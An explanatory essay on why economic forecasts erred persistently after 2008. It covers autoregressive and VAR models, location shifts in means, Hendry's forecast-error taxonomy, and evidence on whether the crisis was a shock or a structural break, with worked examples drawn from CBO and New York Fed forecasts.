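# Why macroeconomic forecasts fail after a structural break: bond yields, unemployment and public finances after 2008

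## How macroeconomic forecasts are made and what happened in 2008

A macroeconomic forecast is an estimate of the future value of a quantity that describes a whole economy, such as output growth, the unemployment rate, inflation or the yield on government bonds. Governments base their budgets on these forecasts, and central banks consider them when setting interest rates. Nearly all of them rely on a statistical model, which is a set of equations whose coefficients the forecaster estimates from past data and then uses to project future values. This method assumes that the averages and relationships in the data will last. Many of them changed around the financial crisis of 2008, and forecasts of some variables continued to be wrong in the same direction for years.

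### From past data to a forecast

The simplest model worth studying has one variable, which drifts back to its average. Economists call it a first-order autoregression. For the unemployment rate *u* it reads:

*u*(next year) = μ + ρ × [*u*(this year) − μ] + ε

Here μ is the long-run average, ρ is the share of any gap from that average that remains after a year, and ε is the unpredictable part of each year's value. Forecasters estimate μ and ρ by least squares, choosing the pair of values that minimizes the sum of squared one-year errors over the sample. To forecast, they set future values of ε to zero and use each year's forecast to calculate the next.

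Suppose the data give an average unemployment rate of 5 percent and a ρ of 0.8, and unemployment is now 9 percent. The forecast is 5 + 0.8 × 4, or 8.2 percent, for next year, 7.6 percent for the year after, 7.0 percent for the third year and 5.4 percent for the tenth. The latest figure affects where the path starts, but the path always returns toward the 5 percent average estimated from the old data. A model whose forecasts return in this way to a long-run average or relationship is called an equilibrium-correction model.

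The same equation shows the difference between a shock and a structural break. A shock is an unexpected disturbance, a large ε, that leaves the parameters unchanged, so unemployment jumps and then drifts back towards 5 percent. A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters themselves. If μ moves to 7 percent, unemployment settles around 7 while the old model keeps forecasting a return to 5. In the first months the two can look identical, because unemployment rises in both cases and nobody yet knows where it will settle. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) cites three economists who warned in October 1941 that relationships from 1935–39 might no longer exist.

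A vector autoregression (VAR) extends the idea to the many variables that forecasters need. It has one equation per variable, and each equation predicts that variable from past values of every variable in the model. Unemployment, for example, is predicted from past unemployment, output, inflation and interest rates. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares economic and budget projections for the US Congress, uses such a model to build alternative scenarios. The number of coefficients grows quickly as variables are added. Yoo (2023), in *Conditional Forecasting With a Bayesian Vector Autoregression*, puts it at about 1,800 parameters for 20 variables with four past quarters of each. A model with that many parameters can fit its sample closely and still forecast badly, which is called overfitting. To guard against this, the CBO starts from the assumption that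 each variable will stay where it is, perhaps with a steady drift, and departs from that assumption only where the data provide strong evidence for doing so.

Standard models of this type still rest on a deeper assumption, which Yoo states openly, that the economy's structure was stable over the sample and will remain so over the forecast. Castle and colleagues describe much the same assumptions in the traditional theory of forecasting, namely that the model represents the economy well and that the economy will not change much before the forecast date. If both were true, the model that fits the past best would be the natural one to forecast with, but Castle and colleagues think neither is realistic.

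Forecasts also differ in the information they use. For a static forecast, the forecaster estimates a model once, on data that end before the test period begins, and uses it to forecast the whole period. Some econometrics software uses "static" to mean nearly the opposite. Jennifer Castle and David Hendry give an example of a static forecast in the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?* They estimated a first-order autoregression on UK monthly output from January 2017 to December 2019 and projected all twelve months of 2020, but the pandemic made the projections badly wrong.

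A rolling forecast comes from a model that the forecaster re-estimates each period as new data arrive. Yoo tested the CBO model this way for 2000 to 2019, each time adding the latest year to a sample that began in 1959. New data affect the estimates slowly. In the sample used to forecast 2009, only four of the 200 quarters came from 2008.

A conditional forecast takes the path of some variable or policy as given. CBO's main economic forecast is conditional because it assumes that current laws generally will not change (Betz 2025, *CBO's Economic Forecast*). Such a forecast can be wrong even when its equations are sound. In February 2009, for example, lawmakers enacted a stimulus package shortly after CBO had published a forecast that could not include it (CBO 2023, *Economic Forecasting Record*).

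Official forecasters rarely publish a model's output unchanged. CBO says its projections involve "analytical judgment", and Castle and colleagues describe intercept correction as an adjustment that forecasters routinely rely on. If the model's last forecast was half a point too high, the forecaster lowers the next one by about half a point. Forecasters also take account of news that is not yet in the data. Their judgement can also be wrong. Before the crisis, staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York examined the rise in house prices and found no convincing evidence that they were too high, according to Potter's (2011) review of the bank's record, *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession*.

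Forecasters seldom use their judgement to predict a recession. Fortune (2025) reported that CBO does not forecast downturns and that its estimates generally return to an expected average. Its projections therefore change little over time. In the January outlook from CBO (2026), unemployment stays between 4.4 and 4.6 percent, and the yield on 10-year Treasury notes, the US government's ten-year debt, stays between 4.1 and 4.3 percent. These projections are the middle of a range of possible outcomes. A month later, CBO (2026) estimated about a two-thirds chance that unemployment in 2026 would be between 3.9 and 5.4 percent, and the same chance that the 10-year yield would be between 3.5 and 4.8 percent.

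### Measuring the error

A forecast error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a positive error, or overshoot, means the forecast was too high. In January 2017 CBO forecast that output growth would average 2.2 percent over two years. It averaged 2.6 percent, so the error was −0.4 percentage points. Castle and colleagues, like many academic writers, subtract the forecast from the outcome, so the signs of their errors need to be reversed before any comparison.

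A run of forecast errors can be summarised by the mean error, the mean absolute error and the root mean squared error. In an invented example, the errors are +2, +1 and −3 percentage points. The mean error is zero, which might suggest that the forecasts were accurate. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and is (2 + 1 + 3) ÷ 3, or 2 points. The mean squared error is (4 + 1 + 9) ÷ 3, or 4.67, and its square root, the root mean squared error, is 2.16 points. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so the 3-point error contributes nine of the fourteen units in that sum. If the last error were +3 instead of −3, the mean error would rise to 2 points and the other two measures would stay the same.

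| Measure | Errors +2, +1, −3 | Errors +2, +1, +3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0 | 2 |
| Mean absolute error | 2 | 2 |
| Mean squared error | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| Root mean squared error | 2.16 | 2.16 |

Only the average error shows the difference between the two columns, and that difference matters most for studying structural breaks. The mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. In the first column that is 0 + 4.67, so all of it comes from scatter. In the second it is 4 + 0.67, so most of it comes from a steady overshoot. A forecaster who had known to subtract 2 points every time would have cut the root mean squared error from 2.16 to 0.82.

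Yoo's test is an example of the last measure. For unemployment one year ahead, the root mean squared error was 1.04 points for a no-change forecast (one that simply repeats the latest value), 0.83 for the VAR and 0.45 for CBO's published forecasts. When Yoo conditioned the VAR on CBO's forecast of output growth, the VAR's error fell to 0.55, and the improvement was especially large during the financial crisis. Most of CBO's advantage over the VAR on unemployment therefore seems to have come from better forecasts of output, though the test cannot separate the effect of judgement from that of the rest of CBO's method. For the 10-year yield, the errors were similar, at 0.56 for no change, 0.49 for the VAR and 0.50 for CBO.

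The same mistake can make a forecast of bond yields too high and a forecast of unemployment too low. Suppose a forecaster expects steady growth and a recession arrives instead. Output grows less than forecast, which is a positive error because the forecast was too high. Employers cut jobs and unemployment ends up above the forecast, which is a negative error. The central bank lowers interest rates and investors move into safe government bonds, so the bond yield ends up below the forecast, another positive error. Tax revenue falls and spending on unemployment benefits rises, so the budget deficit is larger than forecast, although cheaper borrowing offsets a little of that. CBO finds this pattern in its own record, where turning points in the business cycle cause errors in several variables at once. Potter describes it at the New York Fed, whose staff expected too much growth and too little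 unemployment.

### From falling house prices to stimulus, 2006 to 2010

The recession that surprised forecasters began in housing. Average US home prices more than doubled between 1998 and 2006, and household mortgage debt rose from 61 to 97 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), according to Weinberg's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*. Part of the growth in debt came from subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit records), which lenders packaged into securities and sold. Home building peaked in 2006. Prices began to fall in mid-2006 or early 2007, depending on the index, and were down about 30 percent on average by mid-2009, according to Rich's *The Great Recession*.

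As house prices fell, borrowers defaulted and investors who held mortgage-backed securities lost money. In August 2007 investors began to avoid short-term debt that might be backed by subprime loans. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Great Recession* (2017) attributes the severity of what followed to the combination of falling house prices, a financial system heavily invested in housing, and a fragile "shadow" banking sector of lenders outside ordinary bank regulation.

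The US economy entered a recession in December 2007, but the decline was modest at first. In the spring of 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over the failing investment bank Bear Stearns with help from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In September the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the next day the Federal Reserve stepped in to support AIG, a large insurer. The economy then shrank much faster. Real GDP fell 4.3 percent from peak to trough. Unemployment rose from 5 percent in December 2007 to 10 percent in October 2009, four months after the recession had officially ended. Four years into the recovery, unemployment was still above 7 percent.

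The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate, the federal funds rate, from 5.25 percent in September 2007 to between 0 and 0.25 percent by December 2008. It could cut little further, so it tried to lower longer-term rates by buying bonds. In November 2008 it announced purchases of mortgage-backed securities and the debt of the government-sponsored housing agencies, and in March 2009 it added $300 billion of longer-term Treasury securities. Rich puts the first round of purchases at roughly $1.75 trillion. A second round, in 2010 and 2011, added $600 billion in Treasuries. Congress meanwhile passed two packages of tax cuts and spending, the Economic Stimulus Act of 2008 and the much larger American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of February 2009.

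### The Great Moderation

Much of the data behind the forecasts of 2007 came from the Great Moderation, economists' name for the unusually stable period from the mid-1980s to 2007. In *The Great Moderation*, Bernanke (2004), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, cited estimates that the variability of quarterly output growth had halved since the mid-1980s and that the variability of inflation had fallen by about two-thirds. Recessions had also become rarer and milder.

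Economists disagreed about why volatility had fallen. Some explanations were structural changes in the economy, such as better control of inventories, while others were better monetary policy or luck in the form of smaller shocks. Bernanke favoured monetary policy but pointed out that if the cause was luck, there would be no particular reason to expect the calm to continue. Hakkio's fair objection to the luck theory, in *The Great Moderation*, is that the period contained many large shocks, including the stock market crash of 1987, the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and the dot-com crash of 2000, all of which the economy absorbed. Clark (2009) recalls in *Is the Great Moderation Over?* that by the time of the global financial crisis, many economists and policymakers thought the lower volatility was probably permanent.

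Models estimated on the quiet years of the Great Moderation reflected the averages of that period, and forecasters also used those years to calculate their usual margin of error. If forecast errors centre on zero and follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of outcomes should fall within one root mean squared error of the forecast. Potter judged the New York Fed's growth forecasts against errors from 1986 to 2006, and by that standard the outcome for 2008 was far out of range. *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession* (Ng and Tambalotti, 2012), also from the New York Fed, tried to measure how much the quiet years had contributed to making such a recession look nearly impossible. A standard model estimated only on data from the Great Moderation gave it practically no chance, while the same exercise with data back to 1954 made it unlikely but possible.

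## Why a change in the average causes repeated errors in one direction

Some forecasts stayed wrong in the same direction for years after everyone knew about the crisis. Data from a quiet period can explain why forecasters thought a deep recession so unlikely, but not why these errors persisted. In the 1990s the economists Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory in which such errors result from location shifts, which are lasting changes in the average level or average growth rate of a variable.

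In *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, Clements and Hendry (2010) start from premises that most working forecasters would accept. Every model simplifies the economy and is wrong in ways its users do not know about. Those users have to estimate its coefficients from limited data, some of it inaccurate. The economy also evolves, and occasionally it shifts abruptly without warning. Clements and Hendry list the ways a forecast can go wrong and examine whether each mistake averages out to zero. A mistake that averages out makes the errors larger but leaves them on both sides of the outcome, while one that does not pushes them to one side. They find that most of the mistakes that worry model builders average out.

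### Missing variables and changed slopes

Take an invented case in which next year's bond yield depends on this year's inflation:

yield(next year) = 5 + 0.6 × [inflation(this year) − 2] + ε

Average inflation is 2 percent, so the bracket averages zero and the average yield is 5 percent. A forecaster who does not know that inflation matters will estimate the average yield and forecast 5 percent every year. When inflation is 4 percent, the yield averages 6.2 percent and the forecast is 1.2 points too low. When inflation is zero, the yield averages 3.8 percent and the forecast is 1.2 points too high. These errors cancel over time, and leaving out more variables would not change that, because each one, measured from its own mean, also averages zero.

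Forecasts that ignore inflation are less accurate than forecasts that use it, but about as accurate as the model's fit to past data suggested. Castle and colleagues therefore argue that a missing variable cannot by itself cause forecast failure, by which they mean forecasts much less accurate than the forecaster had reason to expect. The proof requires an intercept in the model and, more importantly, averages that stay the same, including that of the missing variable. If average inflation fell to 1 percent, the average yield would fall to 4.4 percent, and a forecast of 5 percent would be 0.6 percentage points too high year after year. Including inflation would prevent that error.

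The errors from a changed slope also average out, provided the average yield stays at 5. Suppose the forecaster does use inflation, and its coefficient rises from 0.6 to 1.0. With inflation at 4 percent, the forecast is still 6.2, but the yield now averages 7. With inflation at zero, the forecast is 3.8 and the yield averages 3. The errors of −0.8 and +0.8 are larger than before but no more likely to fall on one side. The same equation can also be written as 3.8 + 0.6 × inflation. If the slope in that version rises to 1.0 while the 3.8 stays fixed, the average yield rises to 5.8, so a change in the slope alone has caused a location shift.

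Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, show the importance of a change in the mean by simulating 50 observations of a series with a persistence (ρ in the earlier autoregression) of 0.8. They halved the persistence for five periods near the end, then restored it. With an intercept of zero, the mean stayed at zero and the forecasts barely deteriorated, but with an intercept of 10, the mean fell from 50 to about 17 and the forecasts failed badly. For five periods each forecast was higher than the previous outcome, even as the series fell sharply. The charts show a single random draw, but Hendry and Mizon also derive the result algebraically.

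Their result for slopes assumes that forecasts start, on average, from the mean. A single forecast can still miss by a lot. If the persistence of a yield with a mean of 5 falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when the yield is at 7, the old model forecasts 6.6 for next year, but the yield will be 5.8 on average. After a deep recession, many forecasts in a row start from the same side of the mean, so a changed slope could produce a short run of errors in the same direction.

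### A yield model after its mean falls

A forecaster might use a yield model like the autoregression described earlier, with a mean of 5 percent and a persistence of 0.8 a year. If the true mean falls to 2.5 percent and the forecaster keeps the old estimates, yields will settle 2.5 points below the model's mean. The one-year forecast retains 80 percent of that gap, which gives 5 − 0.8 × 2.5, or 3.0 percent. The five-year forecast retains only 0.8⁵ of it, about 33 percent, which gives 4.18 percent. Yields continue to average 2.5 percent, so the forecasts are too high by 0.5 and 1.68 points on average.

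For any horizon of *h* years and any current yield *y*, the calculation is:

forecast = 5 + 0.8^h × (*y* − 5)

average outcome = 2.5 + 0.8^h × (*y* − 2.5)

forecast − average outcome = (1 − 0.8^h) × (5 − 2.5)

| Years ahead | Forecast | Average outcome | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 3.72 | 2.50 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 2.50 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 4.73 | 2.50 | 2.23 |

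The current yield *y* does not appear in the last line of the derivation, so the average overshoot is the same just after the mean falls, when yields are still near 5, as it is years later, when they have settled at 2.5. Using the new yield each year does not reduce the bias.

The formula holds if persistence stays at 0.8, the forecaster keeps both old estimates and the mean does not move again. *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2024) derives a more general version, in which persistence can also change and the estimates can reflect a mixture of old and new conditions. Its main term has the same form, the shift in the mean multiplied by one minus the model's persistence to the power *h*.

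On a chart, each forecast starts from that year's actual yield, close to 2.5, and curves up towards 5. A year later the yield is still close to 2.5, and the next forecast curves up from there. Castle and Hendry call such charts hedgehog graphs in *Can Economists Forecast the Future?*. Their real examples are productivity forecasts from the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, and core inflation forecasts from the European Central Bank.

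The pattern is obvious on a chart drawn ten years later but harder to see at the time. Suppose the unpredictable part of each year's yield has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, which is about the size of the one-year errors in Yoo's test of the CBO model. A bias of 0.5 points is then no bigger than a typical error. The forecaster would need about four years of errors before their average was two standard errors from zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. The bias in the five-year forecasts is much larger, but nobody can check the first of those for five years.

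The bias ends when the forecaster revises the mean, but adding new data to the sample does this slowly. After 40 years at an average of 5 and ten years at 2.5, the average of all 50 years is still 4.5. Re-estimation also changes the persistence, which can matter more. If yields remain far below the estimated mean for years, the model fits better with a persistence closer to 1, and Castle and colleagues show that a shift the forecaster has not modelled pushes the estimate towards 1. With the mean still at 5 but a persistence of 0.95, forecasts made after yields have settled at 2.5 would be too high by only 0.13 percentage points at one year and 0.57 at five. At a persistence of exactly 1, the model becomes a no-change forecast and the overshoot disappears. A re-estimated model can therefore forecast well again even though it describes the economy less accurately than before.

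### The taxonomy of forecast errors

Hendry extended this accounting to models of any form in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (2000). In *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice* (2016), an interview with Neil Ericsson of the Federal Reserve, he sorts forecast errors into nine kinds. A model has three parts, and a forecaster can estimate each part imprecisely, specify it wrongly or fail to anticipate a change in it.

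| Part of the model | Imprecise estimate | Wrong specification | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and trends | Wider errors | Possible bias, for example from unnoticed past shifts | Bias that persists |
| Slopes | Wider errors | Wider errors | Wider errors, if the average stays the same |
| Everything left unexplained | Possible bias, if the latest figure is wrong | Wider errors | A different spread of errors |

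Other versions of the taxonomy divide the errors differently. Clements and Hendry's, for example, has seven main sources. The top right-hand cell stands out in all of them. Hendry and Mizon calculate what each source contributes to the mean and variance of a one-period forecast error. A change in persistence adds nothing to the mean of the error, but increases its variance by the square of the change multiplied by the variance of the series. A shift in the mean of the series adds a constant bias and no variance.

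Hendry told Ericsson that he noticed this while giving a seminar. The term for the change in slope on his slide contained the gap between the latest data and their mean, so it was zero whenever a forecast started from the mean. He told the audience he was astonished. The table treats each source of error alone, but combinations can be worse, as with the missing inflation variable whose average changed.

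### Returning to an equilibrium that has moved

Large forecasting models usually contain several variables that keep a stable relationship in the long run, such as household spending and income. A typical equation predicts growth:

growth = γ + α × [gap − μ] + ε

Here γ is average growth, the gap is the distance between spending and income, and μ is the average size of that gap. The coefficient α is negative, so spending slows when it is unusually high relative to income. If the true values move to γ* and μ* while the forecaster keeps the old ones, the average overshoot one period ahead is:

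(γ − γ*) − α × (μ − μ*)

The yield model is the special case in which γ is zero, α is −0.2 and the "gap" is the yield itself. The formula then gives 0.2 × 2.5, the same half point as before. The other term covers changes in average growth. If average growth falls from 2.5 to 1.5 percent a year, the growth forecast is one percentage point too high every year, and a five-year forecast of the level of output ends up about 5 percent too high.

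The UK Treasury ran into this problem in the late 1980s. The Building Societies Act of 1986 made credit easier to get, and households spent more than their incomes for about three years. In Hendry's account, the Treasury's model kept forecasting a return to normal while the boom continued, because spending was high relative to its old relationship with income. Economists then called such equations "error-correction models". The name was misleading, because the equations correct towards the old equilibrium, which is the wrong direction when the equilibrium has moved. Hendry, who had helped develop these models, told Ericsson that he was partly to blame for the poor forecasts.

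The class of equilibrium-correction models is very large. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, it includes VARs, models that condense many series into a few common factors, and the general-equilibrium models that many central banks use. Some machine-learning methods have the same weakness. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that after a simulated shift, regressions, boosted decision trees and neural networks keep a large, stable bias without retraining, whereas no-change forecasts and exponential smoothing, which gives most weight to recent data, lose theirs within one or two steps. Models differ in how strongly they pull forecasts back to old averages. The CBO's VAR leans towards no change, so its pull should be weaker than that of an unrestricted model.

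Re-estimating a model is riskier when it has several linked variables than when it has one. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2008), in *Forecasting with Equilibrium-correction Models during Structural Breaks*, warn that re-estimating after the equilibrium has shifted can make the long-run relationship disappear from the estimates. They find re-estimating more useful when the break occurs elsewhere and leaves the equation unchanged.

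### Why the right model and the best fit can both fail

In the yield example, the whole bias came from the change in the mean. The model's mean of 5 and persistence of 0.8 were exactly right until the day the mean moved, with no estimation error and no missing variable. In one experiment, Hendry and Mizon gave the forecaster the correct pre-break equation and the future values of its outside variable. When they halved the persistence and the mean shifted, the forecasts failed about as badly as before. A forecaster can use past data to estimate the average of the possible outcomes under the old conditions, but after a location shift that average no longer applies, however well the forecaster has calculated it.

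A close fit to past data therefore does not guarantee a good forecast. Castle and colleagues compared one-quarter-ahead forecasts of annual UK output growth from early 2008 to mid-2011. Forecasts from a VAR were too high by 1.2 percentage points on average, with a root mean squared error of 2.0. Adding terms for past breaks and unusual quarters raised these figures to 1.9 and 2.6. The no-change forecast, which fitted the earlier data less closely than either version, was too high by only 0.1 on average and had a root mean squared error of 1.6. But a one-variable autoregression with the same kind of extra terms had a lower root mean squared error, 1.4, so a model that fits past data closely can still forecast well.

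In a starker example from the pandemic, Castle and colleagues (2024) fitted a first-order autoregression to monthly UK output for 2019 and 2020, including the lockdowns. The model fitted those two years very badly, but its one-month-ahead forecasts for January 2021 to June 2022 were good. When they added three terms for single unusual months and four for shifts in level, the model fitted the lockdowns closely but forecast badly. They argue that the shifts had pushed the simpler model's estimated persistence towards 1, which removed most of the pull towards an outdated mean. They acknowledge that overfitting or an unlucky starting month could also have hurt the more detailed model's forecasts.

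### Drift, offsetting shifts and odd observations

The theory is clearest when an average jumps once and then stays at its new level. Clements and Hendry acknowledge that gradual change may not fit their assumptions well. This matters for bond yields because the 10-year Treasury yield has followed long trends since 1971 and has had no stable average (Bauer 2017, *Bridging the Gap*).

Suppose the mean in the yield example falls by 0.1 points a year for 25 years instead of dropping at once. If the forecaster keeps a mean of 5, the one-year overshoot is 0.02 points in the first year, 0.2 in the tenth and 0.5 in the last. The errors have the sign that the theory predicts, but no clear starting date. Castle, Doornik and Hendry, in *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, treat a run of growing errors with the same sign as a signal that a trend has changed. With half a point of noise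 a year, such a slow drift would take a long time to produce that signal. Re-estimating the mean only partly solves the problem. An average of the latest 20 years reflects the mean of about ten years ago, which was a point higher, and it keeps lagging as long as the drift continues.

Drift of this kind may not count as a structural break. Clements and Hendry argue that whether a break occurs depends on the model as much as on the data. A falling mean breaks a model with a constant mean, but not necessarily one that lets the mean move. Van Dijk, Koopman and colleagues (2012) found in *Forecasting Interest Rates with Shifting Endpoints* that models with a moving mean forecast US yields better. For a drifting variable, the theory therefore explains the direction of the errors well, but their timing less well.

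Shifts that cancel out are an easier test because the prediction is clear. If the mean does not move, the forecasts should not fail, however much else changes. Hendry and Mizon raised the intercept of their simulated series from 10 to 50 and halved its persistence, which left the mean at 100. The forecasting model showed no forecast failure over the ten periods, even though it also omitted a relevant variable.

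An exact match like that is unlikely outside a simulation. In the growth equation, with α at −0.2, a fall of 5 points in the average gap would add one point to the overshoot, so average growth would have to rise by exactly one point to offset it. Castle and colleagues doubt that the terms would cancel, since a fall in one average would probably change the others too. Partial offsets happen, however. In their model of UK unemployment, the rate rises when real interest rates exceed economic growth. Growth collapsed in 2008 and 2009, but the Bank of England's actions also brought long-term interest rates down sharply, and the model forecast unemployment successfully. Many different combinations of changes can also produce the same shift. Hendry and Mizon produced nearly identical falls in the mean by changing different sets of parameters, and concluded that nobody could tell what had changed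 until long afterwards.

A single unexpected observation is the hardest case. Suppose a variable has been at its mean of 5, the forecast was 5, and the new figure is 4.5. With a persistence of 0.8, the model's next forecast is 4.6. The forecaster could instead apply intercept correction, which lowers that forecast by the latest error of 0.5, to 4.1. The right choice depends on what caused the surprise.

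| Cause of the 4.5 | Average next outcome | Forecast of 4.6 | Corrected forecast of 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean fell to 2.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 too high | Right |
| A one-off shock | 4.6 | Right | 0.5 too low |
| A wrong figure (the true value was 5.0) | 5.0 | 0.4 too low | 0.9 too low |

Markets quote bond yields every day, so a wrong figure is unlikely there, but statisticians revise their early estimates of output growth. Castle and colleagues point out that a break and a measurement error look identical in a single data point but require corrections in opposite directions. More frequent data and later revisions can help to separate them after a few periods. The half-point overshoot comes back every year only if there has been a break, but with half a point of ordinary noise it could again take about four years of errors to tell a break from a shock.

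## Was 2008 a structural break or a very large shock?

Economists disagreed about whether the economy had changed in 2008 or had only suffered an unusually large shock, even when they had several years of later figures for hundreds of variables to help them tell the difference.

### What each explanation predicts

In the unemployment model with an average of 5 percent and a persistence of 0.8, a structural break and a large shock produce different patterns of forecast errors. Suppose a single shock lifts unemployment from 5 to 9 percent. The forecast made the year before was 5 percent, so its error is −4 points. The next forecast, 8.2 percent, is right on average, and the errors return to their usual size.

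Suppose instead that the standard deviation of the shocks doubles permanently. The forecast errors still average zero, but the forecaster's usual margin of error is too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve, a band that used to contain 70 percent of outcomes will contain only about 40 percent.

If a structural change raises the average from 5 to 7 percent and the forecaster doesn't notice, one-year forecasts will be 0.4 points too low on average. That error is a tenth the size of the error from the shock, but it recurs every year. A change in the slopes alone makes some forecasts too high and others too low, so in a few years of data it could look like a rise in volatility. More than one explanation can also be true, since an economy can suffer a huge shock and then settle at a new average.

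### The New York Fed's forecasts

In October 2007 the research staff of the New York Fed forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6 percent in 2008. When Potter reviewed the record in November 2011, the official estimate for 2008 was −3.3 percent, so the forecast was 5.9 points too high. Based on errors from 1986 to 2006, 70 percent of outcomes should have fallen within 1.3 points of such a forecast. In April 2008, with the recession already under way, the staff forecast an unemployment rate for the last quarter of 2009 that proved 4.4 points too low, a difference of more than 6 million people. The 70 percent band for that forecast was only 0.7 points on either side.

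Potter thinks unemployment is a fairer test of the forecasts than growth, because statisticians hardly revise it. The growth forecast would have looked less bad against the first estimates of 2008 growth, which were only mildly negative. The staff's inflation forecasts were about as accurate as usual.

If past errors had followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), the unemployment error would have been about six standard deviations. Potter mentions this figure but says the assumption behind it is wrong. The band does not depend on that assumption, because it shows only that about 70 percent of past errors were smaller than 0.7 points. To estimate how rare a 4.4-point error is, however, a forecaster has to guess the shape of the distribution far beyond anything in the sample, which came from about twenty calm years.

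The estimated odds of an error this large depend heavily on the assumed distribution. A normal distribution fitted to the band gives odds of less than one in ten billion. A Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails, can fit the same band and gives odds of about one in 1,300.

The calm years also made the band too narrow. In *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession* (2012), Stock and Watson put the standard deviation of yearly changes in unemployment at 1.1 points for 1959–83 and 0.8 for 1984–2004. If the band were wider in the same proportion, the odds of an error this large would still be only about one in half a million under a normal distribution. For an error of this size, the assumed shape of the distribution matters much more than the choice of years.

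A location shift is unlikely to explain most of this error. With a persistence of 0.8, unemployment closes only about 30 percent of the gap to a new average in the roughly 19 months between the forecast and the outcome, so the average would have had to rise by nearly 15 points to produce an error of 4.4 points. In this simple model, the crash itself was mainly a shock, though it remains unclear what else changed.

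The next forecasts were also consistent with a very large shock at first. Potter found that the staff's forecasts for 2010, made in 2009 and early 2010, were quite accurate. Growth in 2011 was then weaker than the staff had expected, although the outlook stayed within their published range of uncertainty.

### The case for larger versions of familiar shocks

Stock and Watson argue that the recession came from larger versions of shocks that the economy had met before, and that the economy responded in its usual way. They used a dynamic factor model, which explains the movements of many series by a few common influences called factors:

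*X* = Λ*F* + *e*

Here *X* is a list of 200 quarterly US series, *F* is a list of six factors, and *e* is the part of each series that the factors don't explain. The loadings, Λ, measure how strongly each series responds to each factor. The factors follow a VAR. They can't be observed directly, so Stock and Watson estimated them as weighted averages of 132 of the series, using weights and loadings from data for 1959 to the third quarter of 2007.

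They then imagined a forecaster who kept the old loadings but knew the actual values of the six factors up to mid-2011. If the crisis had introduced a new kind of influence, or changed how series respond to the old ones, the model should have fitted worse, but for most series it did not. It explained 89 percent of the variation in unemployment over the 15 quarters from the end of 2007, compared with 84 percent from 1959 to 2007. For employment it explained 96 percent, compared with 92 percent in the earlier period. For output growth the share fell from 73 to 64 percent, because the model missed some of the quarter-to-quarter movement.

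The model failed on the federal funds rate, which it predicted would fall below zero, and on the monetary base, which the Federal Reserve was expanding on an unprecedented scale. Stock and Watson also tested each series for a change in its loadings. At the 5 percent significance level, about 10 of the 200 series should fail the test by chance. About 30 failed, or 24 when the comparison period began in 1984. Most of the 24 measured commodity and materials prices, the length of unemployment spells, or the money supply. Stock and Watson also looked for a seventh factor in the movements that the first six left unexplained, and found nothing unusual.

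The shocks were unusually large, however. In the last quarter of 2008, the model's errors were about eight standard deviations each for housing starts, the VIX (an index of expected stock market volatility) and the TED spread (a measure of stress in lending between banks). By the end of 2009 the errors were back to their normal size, as one would expect if 2008 was a very large shock.

Forecasters did not know the factors in advance, so the exercise supports the claim that most series moved together in the usual way, but not that anyone could have forecast them. Stock and Watson also concede that 15 quarters may be too few for their tests to detect a break. The tests would also miss a new kind of shock if its effects on the wider economy resembled those of earlier shocks, as Stock and Watson think happened when Lehman Brothers failed.

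In a comment published with the paper, the economist Alan Blinder was impressed by the model's fit but doubted the conclusion. He suspected that several surprises of more than five standard deviations meant something virtually unprecedented had happened. A purely statistical model is also a poor way to settle the question, because its data don't include events that have never occurred. Models built before 1973, for example, contained no oil shocks.

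Christopher Sims, the other discussant, checked the result with a six-variable monthly VAR estimated on data to September 2007. Its errors were large and kept changing sign in the last three months of 2008 and the first half of 2009, then returned to their normal size. Sims concluded that the usual relationships failed for several months at the peak of the crisis and then began to work again. Quarterly data smooth out part of that episode. Because the errors kept changing sign, they suggest a burst of volatility, perhaps with relationships that changed for a time, rather than a location shift.

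### Evidence that relationships changed

Two later studies found more lasting changes. Cheng, Liao and Schorfheide (2014), in *Shrinkage Estimation of High-Dimensional Factor Models with Structural Instabilities*, also used a factor model, with 102 monthly series based on Stock and Watson's collection. Their data ran from January 1985 to January 2013. They treated the date of any break as unknown and considered dates within a year of December 2007.

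For each date, their method estimates the loadings before the break and the changes after it, with a penalty for every factor and every set of changes. The penalty sets small estimates to exactly zero, so a change remains only if it improves the fit enough. They found a change under every penalty they tried. When they treated the break date as unknown, two of the three penalty settings also produced one new factor, which mainly affected interest rates, credit and stock prices. Most of the improvement in fit came from the new loadings. With the old ones, the model missed the widening gap between commercial paper and Treasury bill rates and the collapse of employment in durable goods manufacturing. The estimated number of factors before the break was much less certain, ranging from one to five depending on the penalty.

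These results seem to contradict Stock and Watson's, partly because the two studies scaled their models differently. The data determine only the product of the loadings and the factors. If a series starts to swing twice as widely, a loading of 1 on a factor with a standard deviation of 2 describes it as well as a loading of 2 on a factor with a standard deviation of 1. Stock and Watson fixed the scale of the loadings, so wider swings appeared in their model as larger shocks. Cheng and colleagues fixed the variance of the factors, so the same swings appeared as larger loadings. They say this explains some, but not all, of the change they found.

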